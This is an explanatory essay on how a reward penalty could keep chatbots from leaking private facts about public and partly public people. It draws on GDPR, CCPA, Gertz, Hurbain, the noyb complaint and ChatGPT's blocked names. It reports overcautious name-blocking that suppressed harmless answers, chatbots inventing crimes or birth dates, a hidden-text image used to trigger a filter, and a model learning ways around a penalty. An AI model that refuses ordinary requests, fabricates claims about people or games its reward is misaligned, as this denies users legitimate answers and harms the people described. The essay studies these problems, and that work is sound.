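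This would make the minister's case much simpler if she were a California politician. What newspapers reported about her illness could fall outside the act even if she had never discussed it, because widely distributed media had published it. The theft alone would not put the stolen hospital record outside the act, because the information has to be lawfully available. Laws on defamation, medical confidentiality and invasion of privacy could still apply to all four answers.

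California has no exemption based on fame either. Its exclusion depends on where the information came from or what it is about, so it can cover widely reported facts about the kidnapping victim. It might even cover the Enron email addresses, because a federal regulator released them. A developer who turned California's exclusion directly into a reward could permit the kind of leak the penalty was meant to prevent.

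*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* argues for narrowing the "publicly available" category, partly because people often upload information about others, who may not know about it. In one of its examples, someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a large dataset of images and captions scraped from the web. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

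Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to California's act, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. That makes it harder for a developer to argue that a memorised address isn't personal information because it exists only as numbers inside a model. The amendment strengthens the case for preventing leaks, but it kept the exclusion for public information, so it doesn't give developers a reason to suppress a governor's name.

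India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has a narrower exclusion, which covers only personal data that the person has made public or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The minister's television interview would qualify, and so would the declarations of assets and criminal cases that Indian election candidates must file, but a newspaper's report of a leak would not. The act also has no general exemption for journalism, so it may protect an Indian newspaper less than European data-protection law protects a European one. India's test is useful to developers because it depends on who published the information, which a program can sometimes check, and gives no extra weight to the amount of press coverage.

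### Do the rules for journalism cover a chatbot?

The exemptions under Article 85 would help a chatbot developer a good deal because, depending on the country, they can relax the rules on sensitive data, accuracy, objection and erasure. The CJEU doesn't appear to have decided whether a general chatbot qualifies for them.

The argument for treating a chatbot's answers as journalism starts with recital 153 of the GDPR, under which journalism should be interpreted broadly. In an earlier case about the Finnish company Satamedia, the CJEU described journalistic activity as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public by any medium. In *Buivids*, it held that posting a video of police officers on YouTube could count as journalism even though the man who posted it wasn't a professional journalist. A chatbot that explains a minister's budget to thousands of people also gives the public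 information about politics, and some of its answers resemble short news reports.

But the same recital refers to processing "solely for journalistic purposes". Even though Article 85(2) itself doesn't include "solely", a developer would have trouble showing that journalism is the purpose of a chatbot that also writes poems and fixes spreadsheets. The CJEU said in *Google Spain* that a search engine's processing did not appear to be journalistic, even when the page it linked to was. Chatbot developers also usually see none of the individual answers before users do, whereas a newspaper's editors decide what to publish about the minister.

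The later history of the Satamedia case adds to these doubts. The company had published tax data on about 1.2 million people, and Finnish authorities stopped it from publishing the data in bulk. In 2017, the Strasbourg court accepted that decision. Although tax records were public in Finland, distributing them in bulk didn't count as journalism. A model that can recite facts about millions of people on request looks more like Satamedia's database than a newspaper article about one minister.

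The second side seems stronger for a general chatbot. A newspaper that uses a model to help write a story might still rely on the exemption, since its purpose is journalism. Everyone else can still invoke freedom of information in the balancing. Article 17(3)(a) doesn't mention journalism, and the CJEU considers search users' rights under it even though it doubts that a search engine is a journalist. A chatbot developer could likewise invoke the rights of users who ask about the minister. That argument would support true, relevant answers about her public work, but the developer would still be subject to the rest of the GDPR.

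### What regulators have said, and what may change

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a developer can't assume an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its training set, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. This test is hard to meet, as the Enron results show.

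The opinion accepts that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for developing and using a model, if the developer passes a three-step test of interest, necessity and balancing. One consideration in the balancing is what people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether their data was public and whether they knew it was online. The EDPB also lists measures that can help a developer pass the balancing test, including output filters that stop a generative model from repeating personal data. A privacy penalty could plausibly be another. This reasoning does not require a model to withhold every name, and a penalty that targeted private addresses would help the developer more than one that mostly suppressed politicians' names.

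The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and the same balancing of interests. They would also add a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it, but they wouldn't create an exemption for public figures. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, which may differ.

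Even if a model's answer is lawful, the model itself may not be, because the GDPR also covers the collection of training data, the training itself and the use of the model. A reward can directly affect only what the model writes.

### Which legal factors could a reward use?

Several factors in the case law are facts that a program could look up or compare with a reference, and others are judgements about importance, fairness or harm, but most combine the two.

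| Legal factor | What a program could check | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Role in public life | Office held, with dates | Whether this particular fact relates to the role |
| Type of information | Health, religion, criminal cases, home address | Hints that reveal such things indirectly |
| Who made it public | A match with the person's own statement or an official record | How far one disclosure covers related details |
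| Accuracy | Agreement with a reliable reference | Disputed claims and opinions |
| Time elapsed | The age of the event | Whether it still matters |
| Court proceedings | The latest recorded outcome | Whether a summary gives a fair picture |
| Debate of public interest | Weak signs, such as parliamentary questions on the subject | Whether the fact adds anything to the debate |
| Consequences for the person | Known risks, such as disclosing an address | How serious the harm would be in this case |

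The middle column would settle many ordinary examples. If the minister is in office, the answer describes her vote, and parliament's records confirm it, the answer is acceptable without human review. A home address from no official source can be ruled out almost as easily. Only one of the four answers about her illness would clearly need a person to judge it, provided that the developer knew where each fact came from. Without that information, a program couldn't distinguish the television interview from the stolen record.

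Even people with legal training will disagree about some cases. The CJEU considers courts best placed to carry out the full balancing exercise, because it is complex and must account for every relevant factor. Ó Fathaigh notes that the Strasbourg court needs "strong reasons" to replace a national court's balancing with its own if the national court applied the right principles. Two national courts could therefore reach different results on similar facts without either breaching the Convention. If human reviewers split evenly on whether a model may repeat the reports about the minister's health, a single label of "leak" or "acceptable" would make the reward more definite than the law is.

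## Which facts about a public figure should still be penalised?

Careful reviewers can disagree about whether a model should disclose a minister's illness, but many facts about public figures are easier to classify. It is fine for a model to give the Toronto mayor's office number, which exists so that residents can call, but not her personal mobile number, which would let strangers ring her at home at any hour. A detector would mark both as phone numbers and a notability test would label both "public", so neither test would distinguish the two numbers.

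The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a mayor's office phone number (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wants the model to provide the number and counts a refusal as a violation, even on privacy grounds. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal number, the model should decline and offer the office details again.

### Public in a role

It makes more sense to treat a role as public than a whole person. The public's interest in how a mayor votes doesn't extend to her mobile number or home address. Fame doesn't make disclosure safer, since a mayor whom thousands of voters dislike has more to fear from a published home address than a neighbour nobody has heard of.

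The same reasoning applies to people who aren't famous. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model should list some with their contact details. Most notability tests would classify those agents as private, but they advertise their numbers to find clients.

Voters judge character as well as policy. If a mayor campaigns against private schools while her own children attend one, her choice of school seems relevant to voters' judgement of her politics. But this justifies very little disclosure, because an answer can report that her children go to a private school without naming the children or the school.

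A fact should not escape the penalty just because it is already online, as the Enron addresses showed. OpenAI tells its models to refuse requests for private information "even if the information is available somewhere online". A chatbot might take seconds to supply an address that a stalker would need hours to find in a planning application.

The table gives a starting point for each kind of fact, along with reasons to depart from it.

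| Kind of fact | Examples | Starting point | Reasons to depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the role | Office held, votes, published work, awards, office phone number | No penalty | The person left public life long ago |
| Dependent on context | Health, family, date of birth | Check the question and the source | The person announced it, it affects the job, or a relative also has a public role |
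| Normally protected | Home address, personal phone number, identity numbers | Penalty | The address is an official residence, or the user supplied the text |

### Cases where the type of fact isn't enough

Dates of birth are awkward because they are ordinary biography but also useful to fraudsters, since banks use them to check who is calling. Withholding a president's date of birth protects almost nothing because it is already in encyclopedias, and the date can matter to the job, since nobody under 35 can become president of the United States. A town councillor may be protected quite a lot if her full date of birth is withheld and otherwise appears only in a leaked database. The year would be enough for most people who wonder about her age.

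Family facts concern at least two people, and often only one of them has a public role. The name of King Charles III's mother is public because he inherited the throne from her. If a prime minister appoints his brother to the cabinet, anyone judging the appointment needs to know that they are related. A film star's eight-year-old daughter has no public role, and the name of her school could help a stranger find her.

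Whether a fact about someone's health should be penalised depends on their job and on what they have announced, as with the finance minister's illness. A footballer's torn ligament explains why he missed a final, but supporters have no need to know about his treatment for depression unless he chooses to discuss it.

Penalties for home addresses need exceptions too. 10 Downing Street is a prime minister's official residence, but its address is public, so a detector that penalised every residential address would wrongly include it. A short list of official residences would prevent most of these errors. Passport and social security numbers need hardly any exceptions, because questions about someone's public work almost never require them. A detector may confuse a doctor's licence number with these, but patients can use the licence number to check that the doctor is qualified.

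A further exception covers information the user has already supplied. If someone pastes in a letter containing a politician's home address and asks for a translation, OpenAI allows the model to keep the address, provided that it adds nothing sensitive. The reasoning is that a user who already has the letter gains little private information from a translation. A penalty on every address in the output would penalise that translation, so the detector has to compare the output with the prompt.

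OpenAI allows no other contextual exceptions for sensitive personal data, even for historical or informational questions. This is compatible with its statement that privacy depends partly on context, because context helps to decide whether a fact is sensitive. If it is, a user can't obtain it simply by calling the question historical.

### The rules developers already use

*ReLearn*, the unlearning method that trains on deliberately vague answers, includes a rule that a program could apply to each fact. After a language model writes the vague answers, a second prompt has a model judge whether each one creates a privacy risk for a public figure. *ReLearn* lists the person's name, profession, birth date and awards as public, and parents' names, email addresses and home addresses as private. The model reasons step by step before concluding yes or no, and vague answers that get a yes are sent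 back for rewriting. The rule is used to check synthetic training data, not as a reward, but a developer could easily turn each yes into a deduction.

*ReLearn* gives some evidence on whether a model can learn such a division. One of its datasets, KnowUnDo, contains fictional people, including a writer called Priya Gupta. Before unlearning, the model answered a question about how fans could reach her by giving her email address and home address. Afterwards, it referred only to "established communication channels". The model was still supposed to answer other questions, including ones about awards.

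With Llama-2-7b, the method scored 0.88 for forgetting and 0.74 for retention, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest older method in the comparison scored 0.99 for forgetting but only 0.45 for retention. So the model learned to treat addresses and awards differently, and much better than with the older method. But its retention score was 0.98 before unlearning, so it still lost a substantial share of the facts it was supposed to keep. The people are fictional, and the training used supervised examples, so the numbers don't apply directly to a privacy penalty.

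The rule about parents is too rigid. Applied literally, it would count the name of King Charles's mother as a leak. It is also unclear whether the rule covers parents' professions. The other dataset, TOFU, includes a question about a fictional author's parents that the model should continue to answer, and the expected answer gives their professions but not their names. A checker using the prompt would have to guess whether those professions count as private. The prompt used to generate the vague answers also tells the model to avoid names and dates, although the checking prompt classifies a public figure's name and birth date as public. An answer can therefore pass the check while being far vaguer than the check requires.

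OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a PII detector, labels birth dates only when they belong to private people. Both Privacy Filter and the *ReLearn* prompt would allow a famous actor's birth date, but the prompt assumes that the sentence is about a public figure, whereas Privacy Filter has to infer this. Neither treats a president's birth date differently from a town councillor's if both people count as public figures.

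A rule can also be implicit in examples. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset in which each record contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. In one pair, the preferred answer reportedly withholds a chief executive's contact details. Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the standard formula:

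probability that A is preferred to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences more probable. The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so the pair gives no reason for the preference. A reward model could learn from it that executives' personal numbers are private, or simply that refusing is better when a question names someone. The second lesson would also discourage the model from giving out the company's press office number.

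A second pair about the same chief executive would help, with a question asking for the press office's number and a preferred answer that gives it. OpenAI draws the same contrast in its two questions about the mayor of Toronto. In general, it says the model should provide information about public figures that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". A president's birth date plausibly meets both conditions, but a widely leaked home address meets at most the first.

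OpenAI applies the same approach to bulk requests. If a user asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company, the model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. Both a bare refusal and a plan to scrape the web for the data count as violations. This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for an update on 18 August 2026 don't mention privacy, although they list "a few other small changes".

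Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models moves from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses, so it can affect which answers the model learns to give. Principles should work better than a fixed list for cases such as a king's mother, but they leave more to the ranker's judgement, and two rankers might disagree about the same birth date. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

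### The complaint about a birth date

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data-protection authority that ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, identified him as Max Schrems, who confirmed it. Schrems is a lawyer and activist who founded noyb and has spent years challenging Meta's use of personal data.

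According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birthday for Schrems instead of telling users that it lacked the information. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, saying it had no way to correct it. It could filter prompts that contained his name, but it couldn't block the date without blocking everything else about him. OpenAI also reportedly invoked his status as a public figure. Schrems had also asked for a copy of his data, and noyb says OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, where it came from or who received it.

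OpenAI's objection to a name filter is reasonable. Schrems's legal campaigns have repeatedly threatened US technology companies' ability to process Europeans' data, so people have good reasons to ask about him. Blocking all of those answers to prevent one false date would serve the public badly, and possibly Schrems too. Meyer also thought OpenAI's technical claim sounded "about right", since chatbots predict likely words and the influence of particular training data is very hard to trace. OpenAI hadn't responded to him by the time he published, so these accounts of its position come largely from the other side.

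noyb's answer is that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, whatever a company's technology can manage. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a system unable to produce accurate and transparent results shouldn't generate data about individuals. Taken strictly, this could stop chatbots from answering questions about anyone, because they all make some mistakes. But noyb's account also points to a much smaller remedy, which is for the model to admit that it doesn't know. Schrems's public status doesn't help OpenAI much on this point. It may be a reason to publish his real date of birth, but it gives nobody an interest in reading a false one.

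noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate, to order OpenAI to comply with the law and the request for access, and to impose a fine. The case then moved slowly, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the proceedings, records:

- In May 2024, the authority tried to settle the dispute. It said that if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment.
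- In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his request for access, which noyb considered incomplete.
- In September, the authority concluded that the case didn't fall under Austria's sole jurisdiction.
- In January 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units.

noyb still listed the case as pending in December 2025, about 19 months after filing it. No decision seems to have followed, so it remains unclear whether regulators will accept OpenAI's argument.

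The dispute is useful for designing a penalty because it illustrates how many unrelated answers are lost when a filter blocks a name. Suppose that users ask 100 questions about Schrems and two concern his birthday. A filter on his name blocks all 100 answers. A filter on his date of birth blocks two and allows the other 98, but it has to recognise the person, the kind of fact and indirect versions of that fact, such as "he turned 30 on election day". A flat penalty on names makes roughly the same trade-off as the name filter, except that the model gradually learns to avoid the name and may learn ways around the penalty.

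Blocking by name can also miss sensitive information. Cho and Sun give an example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who describes his Parkinson's diagnosis, symptoms and medication to a chatbot. His message contains no name, but someone who knows him might recognise him from the combination of details. An answer about a public figure's daughter or neighbour could identify them in the same way without naming them.

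OpenAI's claim was about the tools it had in 2024. The *ReLearn* results from the following year show that training can suppress some types of fact more than others, at least for fictional people, though it also noticeably damages the others. They don't show that a developer could remove one date about one real person and leave everything else intact.

### False statements are a separate problem

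Blocking Schrems's date of birth would have stopped ChatGPT from giving the wrong one, but it wouldn't have taught the model the right one. A privacy penalty has the same limitation, because it penalises correct and incorrect dates equally, and only the task score rewards the model for giving the correct one.

The task score also has to make admitting ignorance worthwhile. Suppose that a correct date earns 1, while a wrong date and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing then pays even if the model is right only one time in twenty. If a wrong date costs w instead, and the privacy rule doesn't penalise the date, guessing earns more than admitting ignorance only when

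c − (1 − c) × w > 0, or c > w / (1 + w)

where c is the chance that the guess is correct. At w = 1, the model needs to be right more than half the time, and at w = 4 more than 80% of the time. This would address the behaviour that noyb complained about without making the model avoid Schrems's name.

Some measures of privacy count a false answer as a success. *ReLearn* records a fact as forgotten if the answer contains less than 30% of the key details or contradicts the true answer. A model that invented an address for Priya Gupta would score as well as one that withheld her real one. That may be acceptable for measuring how much of the original information remains, but a developer should still penalise the invented address, because it can belong to a real stranger and fans might turn up at the door.

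Privacy training can also introduce errors into facts it was supposed to leave unchanged. When asked about the awards of Marco Rossi, another fictional writer in KnowUnDo, the original model answered that he had been nominated for a prize for his portrayal of historical Italian settings. After unlearning, the model named the same prize but attributed the nomination to a blend of historical and psychological horror. A privacy check based on the *ReLearn* rule would pass both answers, because awards are public. This is only one example, but it illustrates why a developer should check that permitted facts are still accurate, as well as still mentioned.

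OpenAI's Model Spec addresses accuracy partly by calling for citations, where possible, for any personal data the model provides. A grader could then check whether the source contains the claim. The August 2026 update also clarifies how models should handle false premises, which matters if a user asks when a minister went to prison but she never did.

A later noyb complaint concerned an answer that mixed true and false details. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, a Norwegian man called Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT invented the murders, but it correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town.

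A penalty on private facts could have removed the family details and the town, which made the story more believable, but it wouldn't reliably have removed the accusation. A detector for criminal records might have flagged the accusation, but it would also flag an accurate report of a minister's fraud conviction. To treat the two differently, the reward needs a reliable source to check them against and a rule about whose convictions the public needs to know about.

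## How should people who are only partly public be treated?

In 2023, Brian Hood was an elected mayor in Australia. He had earlier worked for Note Printing Australia, a banknote printer owned by the country's central bank, and his lawyers said he was the one who reported bribery there (Fortune, 2023). People have good reasons to ask about his decisions as mayor and his part in the bribery case, but not about his health. A pipeline that can only label him "public" or "private" will either fail to penalize the model for revealing details about his health or penalize it for saying who the mayor is.

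Hood is partly public, meaning public in one role, place, event or period and private otherwise. Sorting facts by type works less well for such people than for presidents, because even ordinary biographical facts can be sensitive. A president's schools, past jobs and home town are in encyclopedias, but the same facts about a kidnapping victim could help a stranger find her.

### A distinction from American defamation law

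American courts have a category for people who are public only on some subjects. It comes from a libel case brought by Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer. After a policeman shot and killed a young man in 1968, the man's family hired Gertz to sue the policeman. A magazine that promoted the views of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, claimed that Gertz had helped to frame the policeman. It also called him a communist and implied that he had a criminal record, without basis.

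Gertz's chances depended partly on whether he was a public figure. Public officials and public figures had to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Private individuals could win with weaker proof. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974), the justices described three kinds of public figure, which lawyers now usually call:

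- **general-purpose**, for someone so famous that he is public "for all purposes and in all contexts";
- **limited-purpose**, for someone who joins or "is drawn into" a particular controversy, and is public only on the issues it raises;
- **involuntary**, for someone who becomes public without doing anything to cause it, which the court thought must be "exceedingly rare".

The court decided that Gertz was none of these. He had published books, held office in civic groups and briefly served on city housing committees, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. In the dispute over the shooting, he had attended the inquest for a private client and never discussed the litigation with the press. The court preferred to look at the "nature and extent" of someone's part in a particular controversy rather than at their general standing.

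A developer could borrow this method by identifying the matter that made the person public, looking at what they did in it, and checking whether a given fact is relevant to it. Hood's report of the bribery would be relevant, but his medical history wouldn't.

*Gertz* is only an analogy here, because it concerns false statements and what someone must prove to win damages for them. It doesn't give anyone permission to publish a true home address. The court's two reasons also don't apply equally well to privacy. The first was that public figures can usually reach the media to correct a falsehood, which doesn't help a famous actor whose real address is published. The second was that most public figures chose a role that invites attention. That reason supports discussing a mayor's decisions, and it also supports protecting a kidnapping victim, who didn't choose to be in the news. Even the category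 of general-purpose public figures is too broad for a privacy penalty, because a world-famous film star still has a private phone number.

In *Gertz*, the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected a test based only on the topic. Three years earlier, several justices had wanted to give publishers the same strong protection for any story of public interest, whoever it was about. That test would treat a kidnapping victim the same as a politician. The *Gertz* majority thought this unfair to private people, and didn't want judges deciding one story at a time which topics qualified. It admitted that broad rules treat some different cases alike, but it didn't think judges could weigh every case separately, and a developer with 16,000 sampled answers to score has much the same problem.

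### Five kinds of partly public people

For each of five hypothetical people, the table gives one fact that the reward should let pass and one that it should penalise. These choices are matters of judgement, and no court has ruled on them.

| Person | Should pass | Should be penalised |
|---|---|---|
| A town councillor | Her vote to close the library | Her fertility treatment |
| A kidnapping victim | The result of the kidnapper's trial | The surname she uses now |
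| A minister's husband | A contract his building firm won from her ministry | His epilepsy |
| A former child actor, now a nurse | The films she made | The hospital where she works |
| A woman who restores sewing machines on video, under a pseudonym, for 4,000 subscribers | The advice in her videos | Her legal name |

**Local officials and professionals** are usually the easiest, because their job determines most of what should be public. *Gertz* quotes an earlier decision that the public's interest covers "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office". For the councillor, this would include a payment from a developer who wants the library site. Her personal debts are harder to classify, because they might matter if she votes on contracts and owes money to a bidder, but are otherwise her own business. Patients need to know if a regulator has suspended a surgeon, but not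 that he is getting divorced.

**People known for one event** need more protection. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons generally advises against a separate article about someone when three conditions hold:

- reliable sources cover the person only in connection with one event;
- the person is otherwise likely to stay out of public view;
- the event wasn't significant, or the person's role in it was minor or poorly documented.

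John Hinckley Jr. has an article because his shooting of Ronald Reagan doesn't meet the third condition. Under the policy, editors should also be careful about naming people who are of interest mainly because of one event, and should often omit a name that hasn't circulated widely. A model, like an article, can explain a crime without naming the victim.

The kidnapping victim is a harder case because hundreds of news stories have already named her. An answer about the trial might reasonably include the name from those stories. The surname she took afterwards isn't part of the case, and revealing it would take away whatever privacy she has regained.

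**Relatives of the famous** don't acquire a public role through marriage or birth. For example, a minister's husband might have epilepsy and own a firm that was paid under a contract with her ministry. The contract makes him public on that one subject, but his epilepsy is unrelated and stays private. It would still be private if the minister mentioned it in an interview, since she can't give up his privacy for him. A program that only checks whether a fact appears in the minister's own statements would wrongly treat it as public.

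**People who have left public life** can still be discussed for what they did in it. Suppose a former child actor now treats patients at a hospital, whose website lists her under her married name. A film historian can discuss her performances fifty years later, but her patients and former fans don't need a chatbot to connect the films to her current workplace. Each fact might be harmless on its own, and the harm comes from an answer that links them.

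**Online personalities with a small audience** may make a pseudonym public and keep their legal name private, as the sewing-machine restorer does. Crediting her advice to the pseudonym is fair, and she would presumably want the credit. If the pseudonym doesn't look like a person's name, a name detector might ignore it and flag her legal name. That would be right in this case, but only by coincidence, because the detector's output doesn't depend on which name she made public. If the pseudonym looked like an ordinary name, the detector would probably flag both.

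### How time changes the answer

A Belgian court ordered *Le Soir* to remove from its archive the name of a driver who was known for one event. In 1994, while under the influence of alcohol, he caused a crash that killed two people and injured three. The newspaper named him in an article of about twenty lines. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), he received a two-year suspended sentence in 2000 and was legally rehabilitated in 2006.

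In 2008, *Le Soir* put its archive online for free. The article, unchanged since 1994, had once taken some effort to find, but it later became the first Google result for the driver's name. He was a practising doctor and feared losing his job or his patients.

The court considered seven things:

- the nature of the archived information;
- the time since the events and since publication;
- whether the information is still of interest;
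- how well known the person is, and how they have behaved since;
- the harm from keeping it online;
- how easily people can find it;
- the effect on freedom of expression, especially of the press.

Time is only one factor, so no fixed number of years would settle a case. The court thought the article had become a kind of "virtual criminal record" for someone who had served his sentence and wasn't well known. The order replaced his name with an X and left the rest of the article in place.

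The judges split 12 to 5, according to Tomlinson (2023) in *Case Law Strasbourg Hurbain v Belgium*. Media Defence's *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium* calls the decision an unnecessary extension of the right to be forgotten. The worry about altering press archives is serious, since historians depend on them. It is a weaker objection to a privacy penalty, because a model that leaves out the driver's name doesn't change the newspaper's copy. It would matter more if people came to rely on chatbots instead of archives.

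The age of an event is a reason for a reward to protect a driver's old drink-driving conviction, but a poor reason to protect a minister's voting record from the same year. The minister's votes were public acts, and historians will want to know who cast them. Age can also become less important if the person's role changes. If the driver ran for office on a promise to reform the drink-driving laws, voters would have a new reason to know about his conviction. A reward that counts years can't account for this without information about what he is doing now.

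### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it tried to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, and Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five of them. The table combines that article with The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) and an essay by Jonathan Zittrain that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reprinted.

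| Name | Who it probably referred to | Reported background |
|---|---|---|
| David Mayer | Unclear | OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake |
| Brian Hood | The Australian mayor | He threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he was guilty in the bribery case |
| Jonathan Turley | A US law professor and television commentator | He wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him |
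| Jonathan Zittrain | A Harvard law professor | OpenAI found false statements about him in a spot check |
| Guido Scorza | An Italian regulator | He had publicised his requests to block content using his personal data |
| David Faber | A CNBC news anchor | None reported |

OpenAI told Zittrain that it treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or to stop persistent false statements. It traced the behaviour to a patch from early 2023 and said it planned to build something more refined. A spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but wouldn't discuss individual cases. The reported reasons for the blocks are therefore partly guesswork, except in the case of Zittrain, who had never asked for one.

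By 3 December, OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer". The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that ChatGPT still failed on the other five names, and Zittrain's was still blocked when he published his essay on 17 December. No later report seems to establish whether or when OpenAI unblocked those five names.

#### Everyone with the same name

ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" is the clearest example of the problems with applying a rule to a name. Some users guessed that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, but Ars Technica found no evidence for this and estimated that hundreds or thousands of people might have the name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside also showed that someone could make ChatGPT stop by giving it an image with the name hidden in faint type.

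Another David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, was affected by a similar mistake for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. The professor's family said this disrupted his travel, payments and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case was related to ChatGPT's block.

Like a filter on Schrems's name, the blocks also removed harmless answers. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out, although a question about the centre should bring up his role there. Hood's block may have stopped the false claim about him, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that he was a mayor or had reported the bribes.

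After the fix, the magazine Entrepreneur asked ChatGPT about David Mayer. ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context. That's a good answer to an ambiguous question, but a flat penalty would still deduct λ because the answer contains the name.

#### A filter, not a trained habit

Several signs suggest that ChatGPT's model could still write these names and that a separate filter blocked them. The block did not apply to OpenAI's API, its service for outside developers. ChatGPT wrote Zittrain's name if it included his middle initial. It also sometimes stopped shortly before the name and sometimes partway through it, as if another program were checking the text with a slight delay.

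The incident is therefore evidence about name-based rules, not about the effects of reinforcement learning. A privacy penalty changes the model itself, so its effects would normally carry over to the API. They would also be harder to notice, because no error message would appear, and harder to undo. OpenAI fixed the "David Mayer" problem within days of the first reports, whereas a developer would probably have to train the model further to reverse a learned behavior.

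The reward could still cause the same mistake. Suppose one David Mayer asks for privacy and the developer adds his name to the detector's list. Every answer about the theatre professor of the same name would then lose reward too, and the model could not learn from those scores which of the two men had made the request.

### Three policies for doubtful cases

Even with good data, a pipeline will often be unable to determine whether a fact belongs to someone's public role. The developer can treat the person as private, treat them as public within their known role, or apply no penalty.

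An example with invented numbers shows how the errors change. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 doubtful statements, 80 acceptable and 20 harmful. The pipeline can connect 60 of the acceptable statements to a known role but not the other 20 acceptable ones, perhaps because a councillor is missing from the database. Four of the harmful statements look relevant to a role but aren't, such as the details of an illness in an answer about a councillor's missed votes.

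| Policy | Acceptable statements penalised | Harmful statements not penalised | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as private | 80 | 0 | Users who ask about local affairs, and people who lose credit for their work |
| Treat as public within the known role | 20 | 4 | People whose role is missing from the data, users who ask about them, and people whose private facts resemble public ones |
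| Apply no penalty | 0 | 20 | People whose private facts the model reveals, including those who share a public person's name |

Treating everyone whose status is in doubt as private protects the kidnapping victim completely, but it makes the model worse at answering questions about councils, schools and local courts, for which people often have few other sources. It would also make the model less likely to credit people like the sewing-machine restorer.

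Applying no penalty for partly public people is simplest, and users would notice nothing wrong. The harm falls on people who may never use the model or find out what it outputs about them. Different people can also ask a chatbot about the same victim repeatedly, so a single leak can reach many of them.

In this example, using the known role produces 24 errors, compared with 80 when the penalty applies to everyone and 20 when it applies to no one. Counting errors equally would favour applying no penalty, which seems wrong when one error omits a name and another reveals a victim's new surname. Whoever designs the reward must decide how much more heavily to penalise the second. The role policy makes sense if four leaks are much better than twenty and the developer can accept losing some correct answers.

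Restricting an exemption to certain topics also limits the damage from mistaken identity. If a pipeline confuses a private David Mayer with the theatre professor, a blanket exemption would let the model disclose the private man's debts or address. An exemption for theatre history wouldn't cover that information.

Treating someone as private by default still makes sense when the pipeline finds no public role for them. This protects a kidnapping victim, though it also wrongly treats a councillor as private if their town keeps poor records.

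## Can a detector tell a public mention from a private one?

The words around a town councillor's name usually show whether a sentence is about her vote on the library or her fertility treatment. A database that lists her as a councillor can't show this. Presidio detects by type, so it would mark her name in both sentences. A context-aware detector could mark it only in the sentence about her treatment.

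### Context can mean different things

Some context-aware detectors don't try to separate public from private. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to remove personal details from a user's message before it goes to an outside chatbot, except for details the chatbot needs. In the paper's example, a warehouse supervisor with back pain asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. The detector should keep the job and the back pain but mask the supervisor's town and children.

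A rule that allows personal information when the answer needs it suits a question about who was US president in 1995, which needs a name. But it works badly as a privacy rule for answers, because it would allow the mayor's home address whenever a user asked for it. The training data also contains few relevant names. Of the 464 names in the CAPID dataset, 99% are labeled low relevance.

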